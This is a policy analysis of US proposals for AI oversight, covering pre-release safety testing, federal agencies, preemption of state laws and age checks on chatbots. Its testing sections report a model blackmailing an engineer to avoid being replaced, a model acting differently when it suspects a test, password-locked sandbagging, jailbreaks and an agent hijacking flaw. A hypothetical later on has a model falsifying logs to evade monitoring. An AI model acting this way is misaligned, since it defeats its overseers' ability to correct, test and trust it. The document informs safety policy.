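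Testers also check a model's safeguards by attacking the finished product with "jailbreaks," prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. A model with dangerous knowledge might be acceptable if its safeguards hold. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testers have to judge it mainly by its abilities.

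Other tests examine how a model behaves when testers give it a chance to cheat, deceive or escape supervision. In one that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in 84% of runs it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, so the result shows that blackmail was possible but is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

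Safety tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day. Testers are more likely to find such failures if they look for the conditions that make them likely, which takes skill and time.

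### What government testers have found

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both rely on agreements with companies and have found serious problems.

In July 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It used that access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but customers were already using the product.

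The British testers had more time. They began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, and continued with GPT-5. They sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. OpenAI also gave them unusually deep access, including versions of its models without some of the safeguards, so both time and access help explain why they found so much.

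In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were getting harder to find. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected partners, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real attack would have been harder.

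These results make a good case for government testing but a weaker one for making it compulsory, because the companies gave testers access voluntarily. The argument for a legal duty is that a company can otherwise refuse testing or allow too little time for it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. Warner's 45 days would have been too short to find them, although testers are better equipped now.

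### What 45 days would have changed for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 is a test case for the proposal. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI did additional safety tests, Lau and colleagues reported. It then released them to everyone. A White House official said the government had not formally approved the release because "no such permission is required or granted."

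If CAISI's access began with the preview, a 45-day rule would have delayed the general release by about 31 days, and the 21-day rule in Warner's July bill would have delayed it by about a week. If CAISI had already had the models for a month before the preview, neither rule would have changed the date. A company that plans ahead can shorten or avoid the delay by giving the government access while it runs its own tests.

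If OpenAI's preview for partners had counted as a release, the company would have had to provide access to the models 45 days before it. The bill should allow small previews during the testing period, especially for organizations that need to prepare. Under the July bill, operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure could try out a new model in a secure government facility before its release, see what it might do to their systems, and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same model.

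An extra month would probably have helped most with fixing any flaws the tests found. A skilled team can find a jailbreak in two weeks, but OpenAI would then need time to change its safeguards, and CAISI would need time to attack the new version. Trials with human volunteers also take longer than automated tests. CAISI has published nothing showing that an extra month would have uncovered a particular danger in GPT-5.6, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

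Late changes would need a separate rule because developers often adjust a model until shortly before release. Without one, a company could submit a weak version for testing and release a stronger one. But if every change restarted the 45 days, companies would put off improvements, including safety fixes. The board could restart the period only for changes that noticeably raised a model's abilities or weakened its safeguards, and run a short set of tests on the final version to check for them.

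### The Energy Department and independent reviewers

S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much computing costs about $140 million, so the bill would cover fewer developers than the Sanders–Casar charter. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, which have large computers and staff who can legally test a model's knowledge of nuclear secrets. Its expertise in how chatbots treat their users is less obvious.

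Developers could not release a model without taking part in the program, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to the bill's full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. They would not have to pass any test. The department would give each company a formal report and, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licenses. It would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

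The testers would look for dangers including deception, loss of control, threats to infrastructure and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes one of the bill's sponsors as saying it would put a federal body "on the lookout" for such threats. A laboratory can test whether a model writes working attack code, but not whether it will erode the labor market, because that depends on what employers do with it. The department could study that question, but the study should not hold up the safety tests.

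S. 2938 is worth watching because Republicans have shown interest in it. In September its two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley also wrote in The Washington Post that testing models before release should be mandatory for national security reasons.

Manny Rutinel, the representative-elect from Colorado, campaigned for independent safety reviews before major releases. His proposal is much less detailed than the bills, and "independent" could mean government testers or private ones. Private reviewers could supplement the government's few experts, but a developer that chose and paid its own reviewer could pick a lenient one. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest when they audit the companies that pay them. The government could avoid this by assigning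 a reviewer to each model and charging the developer. Rutinel would also have to define "major," since a company can give a powerful model a name that suggests a minor release.

### Models that recognize a test

A model could pass a safety test and still be dangerous if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. In an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic ran in 2025, the model wrote in about 13% of conversations that it thought someone might be testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results were partly due to suspecting a test.

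Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on customers' real tasks. They can also examine a model's internal signals, as Anthropic did, and keep monitoring after release. None of these fully solves the problem, because a more capable model may also be better at telling a test from real work.

A model might also hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this in 2024 by training models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. This supports the July bill's demand for weights, since testers who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it. But each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. The board could instead have its staff retrain models on the developer's computers, in a separate area that the developer could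 not monitor.

### Dangers before release

A rule about release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. Companies also often use new models internally to write code and do research before customers get them. A model could steal its own weights or sabotage its successor during this internal use, before release.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organizations asked Senate leaders in a September letter to require independent evaluations before companies deploy models, whether internally or externally. S. 2938 comes closest to this. Its duties apply once a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could in principle ask for an unfinished model.

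Warner's September bill would address internal dangers mainly through safety plans and incident reports. That may be enough for a model studied by a few researchers, but not for one that thousands of agents use across a company's systems. The board could require tests before a company first gives a model broad access to its own computers. This would burden developers more than testing before release, because it would delay their research as well as their sales. A shorter period, perhaps a week or two for conduct and containment tests, would be easier to justify than another 45 days.

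### Scarce testers and delay

The government would need many more testers. If ten developers each released four frontier models a year and every evaluation took the full 45 days, the board would be running about five evaluations at a time, each needing specialists in hacking, biology and model behavior. CAISI is poorly prepared for this. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

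The Institute for Security and Technology saw the same weakness in another plan for mandatory CAISI tests, which let a company release its model if the agency missed a deadline. The requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. Warner's bill could have the same problem. Letting the board extend the deadline whenever it fell behind would be worse, because Congress could then stop AI releases by underfunding the board. Charging developers fees would help, as would testing models with new abilities first and checking minor updates only briefly.

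Delaying a release can also hurt users. A better model may find security flaws that defenders need to fix, and customers can turn to foreign models while they wait. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek after their release. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Holding back a safer American model for a month would do little good if people used a model like DeepSeek's instead. This is a reason to keep the delay short and give defenders early access, but a much weaker reason to skip the tests, because the most capable models can do things that the foreign ones cannot.

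## Who would be in charge, and what happens to state laws

Democrats agree more on the need for federal oversight of AI than on who should provide it. Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department. El-Sayed wants a cabinet-level agency and public ownership of the labs that build frontier models. Wiener campaigned for a federal body for AI safety and security. Several bills with Republican sponsors would give the work to existing departments. Congress would also have to decide whether states could keep their own AI laws.

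### Federal oversight today

No federal agency has general power to supervise AI developers. The voluntary testing framework in Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). An executive order can direct federal employees, but it cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a law already gives the president that power. The next president could also cancel the order at once, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

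As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that this left outsiders unsure which models it covered. The phrase "de facto licensing" is fair if companies feel unable to refuse, but a company that ignored the framework would not be breaking any law. Nobody outside the government could check whether officials treated two developers alike.

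CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had no funding without congressional approval, Gizmodo reported in June in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation of AI*. A House draft would give the center $300 million for three years of evaluations, according to the article.

The government's powers to compel AI companies come from laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June with an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose an export-license requirement on one company without publishing a rule. The Federal Trade Commission can sue an AI company that deceives its customers, as it can any other company. Neither power gives officials a regular way to examine a model.

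Some senators want existing agencies to do more. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, and to have agencies test more rigorously for models that escape their sandboxes (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). A week earlier, Cantwell had released her own principles for legislation, which include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and in line to chair it in January, so her preference for testing by existing agencies may count for more than the campaign promises of new members.

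### New agencies and old ones

Two of the designs in the table would use the Commerce Department. Both come from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they replaced its sections on frontier models with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

| Design | Who would choose the head | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
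| Department of AI (Sanders–Casar) | President, with Senate approval | Refuse or revoke a charter; supervise the removal of dangerous abilities |
| El-Sayed's agency | Probably the president, with Senate approval | Police AI companies; the government would also own frontier laboratories |
| CAISI under the June draft | Commerce secretary | Evaluate models |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act | President, with Senate approval, for the commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency |

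The June draft would have written CAISI into law with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The secretary could fill the post quickly, but the Senate could not question the nominee. The FRONTIER Act would give the routine work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive developers' reports of serious incidents, according to Trahan's announcement on Capitol Releases.

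Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best Shot at AI Governance*. The secretary could therefore stop a training run before the model had any customers, which the Kill Switch Act would not allow. Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

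Wiener's federal body is still a campaign promise, so he would have to settle its leadership and powers in a bill. His record in California suggests he is flexible about them. SB 1047 originally included a new state division for frontier models, but he dropped it during negotiations and kept a nine-member board. SB 53 relies on the state's attorney general and its existing emergency services office.

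El-Sayed's agency is harder to classify. Reuters described it as independent, but the head of a cabinet-level agency normally serves only as long as the president wants. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, is independent in that it belongs to no department, but the president can fire its administrator at any time.

Congress could not easily give a single head more protection from being fired. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down limits Congress had set on the president's reasons for firing the bureau's lone director. Commissioners who run an agency together used to be harder to fire, but in 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued.

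Any of these bodies would therefore probably answer to Trump, who opposes mandatory rules. A powerful department could do very little under him, or use its powers selectively. Congress can reduce both risks by setting deadlines for decisions, requiring published reasons and letting someone outside the administration enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in seek its fines too, so a developer could be fined even if a friendly administration ignored its violations.

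Using an existing department would be faster, since the Commerce Department already has offices, lawyers and a testing center. But its job is also to promote American business, and a secretary who helps a company sell its models abroad might be reluctant to suspend one of them. A new agency could have safety as its only job, but it would start slowly, as the consumer bureau did.

### Owning the laboratories

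Public ownership would give the government much more control than supervision would. A regulator can forbid a dangerous training run, but an owner can also decide what a laboratory works on and how much it spends on safety. The public would also receive the profits. Sanders's proposed fund is a weaker version of this idea, because a government can hold a large stake in a company without running it.

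Buying the laboratories would be extremely expensive because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, so a bare majority would have cost more than $250 billion at that price. Strict rules might lower the price, but owners would then argue in court that the government had pushed down the value of what it planned to buy.

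The 2009 rescue of General Motors is a useful precedent. The Treasury put about $50 billion into the company and ended up with 61% of it, but officials chose to stay out of daily business decisions. The government sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss of roughly $11 billion. If it took the same approach to an AI laboratory, the public would own the company, but its managers would still make the safety decisions.

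If the government did take charge, the president would gain direct control of some of the world's most capable AI. People who worry about the Kill Switch Act's effect on a company like Anthropic would have far more reason to worry about this. El-Sayed's supporters could reply that this control already belongs to a few executives whom voters can't remove. That is somewhat persuasive, but it is a reason to put checks on whoever is in charge, which public ownership alone does not do.

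Owning a technology also conflicts with regulating it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. El-Sayed could avoid the same conflict by putting the government's shares in one body and its inspectors in another.

### The argument over a Senate committee

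Senators are also arguing about how to organize their own work on AI. In September Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the election the idea became part of the contest for majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on November 19. He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside evaluators, reduce cyber and biological risks and hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

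Van Hollen instead proposed a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both chambers, and a stronger oversight role for the committees that already deal with AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The Senate can create a select committee by itself, but it needs the House to agree to a joint one. A joint committee could spare executives from giving the same testimony twice and help the two chambers settle on one bill.

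Whether the new committee could write legislation matters more than which chamber its members came from. When House Democrats created a select committee on climate change in 2007, they gave it no power to write bills, partly because John Dingell, whose committee handled energy, objected to losing control of the subject. The climate committee held dozens of hearings, but Dingell's committee and others continued to write the bills. Cantwell and the other incoming chairs would have the same reason to protect their authority over AI.

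A committee with full powers has its own dangers. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote the nuclear laws and oversaw the commission that applied them. Its members became experts, but also so committed to nuclear power that they were poor critics of it, and Congress abolished the committee. For the next two years, an AI committee would probably do the most good by investigating incidents and sharing its staff with the committees that write the bills. Setting one up should not delay hearings that existing committees could hold in January.

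### Federal plans that would keep state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress decides how far each law's preemption goes. For example, Congress lets states set a minimum wage above the federal one but bars them from regulating airline fares. If a federal law does not include a rule on preemption, state laws usually remain in force unless a company could not obey both the state and federal laws or the state law would obstruct the federal one.

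Two House plans reported in late November would make federal AI rules a minimum that states could exceed. One would also let federal officials order a company to correct problems. Such an order is useful when a full shutdown would be excessive. For example, officials might tell a developer to repair its test environment before running more agents in it.

Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of one of these plans, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Developers of frontier models would need to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman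 Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said it would bring in outside reviewers and leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards.

Maloy's support shows that not only Democrats want to keep state laws. The sponsors were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text, so they may change the terms before introducing a bill.

### The Senate draft

In September Senate negotiators were considering a different bargain, with strong federal powers and no separate state rules. Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Stan, summarizing Reuters' reporting, wrote that developers would have a "duty of care," meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

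Unlike a list of required tests, a duty of care covers dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. But developers may not know in advance whether they have done enough to meet it. A court would probably compare a company's precautions with those of other developers. There are only a few, and if they were all careless in the same way, the comparison would be of little use.

The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department's testers, said he was working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Before the August recess, he had canceled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety.

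The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Democrats could then keep the draft's blocking power and try to drop its preemption, though preemption may have made the rest acceptable to Republicans.

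### One incident, three states

Three states have laws on frontier AI safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

Suppose that on the morning of Monday, March 1, 2027, staff at a large developer confirm that one of its models has been falsifying logs to get around its monitoring during ordinary work inside the company. They conclude that this behavior materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt.

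California law counts four kinds of events as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The falsified logs fit the fourth kind, so the company would have 15 days, until March 16, to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident had put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have had to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

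New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so its report would be due on Thursday morning, March 4. Illinois would also get a report. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could later check whether the company had followed its own safety procedures during an incident like this one.

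What remained of these duties would depend on the federal plan.

| Federal plan | Report to the federal government | Reports to the three states |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | None specific to AI | All three |
| June draft | Within 15 days | Probably none for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Within 72 hours | Depends on whether the bill reaches existing laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Required | All three |
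| Senate draft | Terms unpublished in September | Probably none |

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. The federal government would have received one report, and state officials might have learned of the falsified logs only if federal officials told them.

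The FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the federal reporting period from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, counted four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm. The federal government would therefore hear about more near misses than California does. The power to suspend a model is much narrower. It requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might learn of the falsified logs and still have no authority to stop the model.

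The FRONTIER Act's effect on the three states is less clear. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, it would stop states from creating new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. If "new" means laws passed after the federal one, the company would still send its three state reports. But the sponsors promised a "uniform national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, and leaving three state laws in force would not create one. Congress should settle this by naming the state laws it means to replace.

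Under either reading, states could still enforce general laws that do not single out developers, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set conditions for the AI that their own agencies buy. For example, a state could use its consumer law to act against a hospital whose AI system misled patients.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks of AI cross state lines. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they praised much of the states' work as serious but said that a framework written by both parties would be more likely to survive changes of government. A developer also normally trains one model for the whole country. If one large state required a change to the model, the company would probably make it everywhere, and people in the other 49 states would be affected by a rule that their representatives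 had not approved.

A national rule could also be easier on small developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The June draft would have replaced it with transparency duties for frontier developers only, exempting startups and open-source projects, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. But this would also have removed information that artists and publishers want about whose work went into a model, a concern that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

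OpenAI also favors a national standard, and warns that "chaos at the state level" would make safety rules less durable. Until Congress acts, it wants states to keep agreeing on the same core duties, as it says California, New York and Illinois have done. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents among those duties. The similarity between the states' rules weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for now, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to send three similar reports about the same incident.

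Conflicting requirements would be a better reason for preemption than duplicate paperwork. If one state required developers to keep detailed records of users' conversations and another required them to delete those records, no company could obey both. California has already adopted a simpler remedy for duplicate reports. Its SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own.

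### The case for state authority

States have acted on AI while Congress has not. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as a test bed whose reporting rules can produce evidence for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the state's choices in carrying out the law, SB 53, will also affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. Overriding SB 53 in its second year would end the test before anyone knew much about its results.

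ARI and the other advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked for a strong federal floor and for states to keep the right to go beyond it. They did not want Congress to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The choice in the Senate draft is harder than that description suggests, because none of the three state laws lets officials block a model's release. Giving up three reporting laws for a working power to block dangerous models might be a good trade, but it would be a bad one if the president never used the power.

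ARI would accept limited preemption if the federal system were strong enough. Under its published conditions, Congress could override state rules only for the jobs the federal government had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. People could still sue under state law, and a company could not defend itself just by showing it had followed the federal rules.

The last condition addresses a problem illustrated by *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a patient sued the maker of a heart catheter that had burst during his surgery. The Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on medical devices barred his state-law claims because the FDA had approved the catheter before it went on sale. A broad preemption clause in an AI law could similarly bar state-law claims by families who sue over a chatbot. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves such lawsuits.

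Narrower preemption has already won some support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt yet but said Congress should not pass it in that form. He thought a similar bill that preempted less and gave federal officials somewhat more authority would be an excellent first step. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and endorsed the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. It also signed the September letter asking Congress to let states go further, so its endorsement probably does not extend to the preemption that remains in the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to that preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

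If the federal override of state laws began the day the president signed the bill, but the Commerce Department needed two years to write its reporting rules, a developer might have nobody to report to in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

### The administration's moves against state laws

Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to restrict some federal broadband money for states with such laws and asked other agencies to consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks, then Trump's main AI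 adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. In February the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed a Republican bill on AI transparency, which may help explain why Maloy wants to protect her state's authority. In March the White House recommended that Congress override state laws the administration considered too burdensome.

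Members of both parties opposed the December order. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that "an executive order can't block states," and he was right that the order can't do so by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicted with a federal law or the Constitution. The department could argue that California was regulating business nationwide. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

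The threat to funding might be more effective, because a state with poor internet service could lose money long before a court ruled. It is also open to challenge, because Congress controls federal spending and states must have clear notice of a grant's conditions when they accept it.

Congress has twice declined to give Trump the override he wanted. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and negotiators left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill that December. States kept enacting AI laws after Trump's order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks later, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

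## Age checks on chatbots

Manny Rutinel, the representative-elect from Colorado who wants independent safety reviews, also campaigned for age checks and parental controls on AI chatbots for minors. The two measures can conflict, because an age check lets a company shut minors out even if their parents would allow them to use the chatbot, while parental controls leave that decision to the family. Rutinel will have to decide how to combine them when he writes a bill.

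Senators have introduced bills of both kinds. One from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and colleagues from both parties relies on parental control and would ban targeted advertising to children, according to Curtis's office. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the parental-control approach in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), arguing that Congress would be making a choice that belongs to parents.

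### The GUARD Act

The most developed federal text on age checks is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), S. 3062. Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with Blumenthal, Warner and other senators from both parties. It would ban anyone under 18 from using "AI companions", even with a parent's permission, and require companies to verify that every user of these companions is an adult.

The original bill required age checks for nearly every general-purpose chatbot, but the Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the requirement to companions. The amended bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction and meets at least one of two other conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or responds to the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character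 or social entity. A bot that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as a store's return policy, is exempt.

An app that sells virtual girlfriends clearly qualifies, but a general assistant is harder to classify. A student might ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and then tell it about a breakup. If it replies with sympathy, a prosecutor could argue that it has simulated an emotional interaction and responded to an emotional disclosure. OpenAI could reply that one kind conversation is not a relationship, but the definition covers emotional interactions as well as relationships. A company could avoid the question by making its assistant more reserved, or by putting a warmer version behind an age check.

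The law would take effect 180 days after the president signed it. On that day companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the owners proved they were adults. They would also have to check new users at sign-up and repeat the checks periodically, though the bill sets no interval. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. Companies could use an identity document, age information from a bank, app store or operating system, or any other "commercially reasonable" method of determining whether a user is an adult.

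The U.S. attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill would also make it a crime, with fines up to the same amount, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide or violence. These criminal provisions would apply to all chatbots, not only companions, as would a duty to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are talking to an AI.

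A company would have to exclude users whom its age check identifies as minors, but it would not automatically break the law if a minor got past the check. The check must work with "reasonable certainty," which the bill does not define. Because each violation could cost $250,000, a cautious company might demand identity documents from everyone. Congress could make that less likely by specifying an accuracy test and a passing score.

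The committee approved the bill in late April 2026, and it was still awaiting a Senate vote in June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). On June 29 the House overwhelmingly approved a separate package on children's online safety, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that the Senate had different versions of some of its measures. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless," as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported.

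In November senators were trying to use the annual defense bill to pass child-safety legislation. Their amendment contained a bill by Hawley and Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It did not include the GUARD Act, which, like the other pending bills, will lapse on January 3 unless it becomes law first.

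### Four ways to check an age

**Checking an identity document** is the most reliable method. The user photographs a driver's license or passport, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the birth date. The software usually compares the photo on the document with a new selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's ID. An outside company often does the check, and it can tell the chatbot company whether the user is an adult without sharing anything else.

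**A face estimate** requires only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the person's age from their appearance. This doesn't require identifying the person, and the company can delete the image immediately. Some products estimate age from a voice or hand movements instead.

**Inference** estimates a user's age from information a company already has. *Part E* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government paid for in 2025, lists school year, past purchases, email metadata and patterns of device use as possible clues. A chatbot company also has users' conversations, which may mention tenth-grade homework. Inference works poorly at sign-up, when a new user has no history, so it would be hard to use alone under the GUARD Act. It suits the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act better. That bill would require companies that can estimate age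 from behavior to limit features for minors, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*.

**A device signal** moves the check to the phone or app store. A parent or adult user enters an age once, and the operating system sends each app the user's age group. The Digital Age Assurance Act that Lummis and Barrasso co-sponsored in July would work this way. But the GUARD Act expressly accepts a device's age information only if it comes from a verified identity document. If Congress passed both bills, a birth date that a parent typed into a phone would probably not be enough for a companion app.

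| Method | Data it takes | Who could keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name, birth date, photo, often an address and a selfie | Checking company, and the chatbot company if it does its own checks |
| Face estimate | A selfie or short video | Checking company, unless the estimate runs on the user's phone |
| Inference | Account history, purchases, possibly conversations | Chatbot company, which usually has the data already |
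| Device signal | An age or birth date, and an identity document if the law requires proof | Apple, Google or another operating-system or app-store company |

### How accurate face estimates are

NIST, the federal standards institute, has tested software that estimates age from a person's face on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the estimates were from people's real ages. In results updated to August 2025, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the software.

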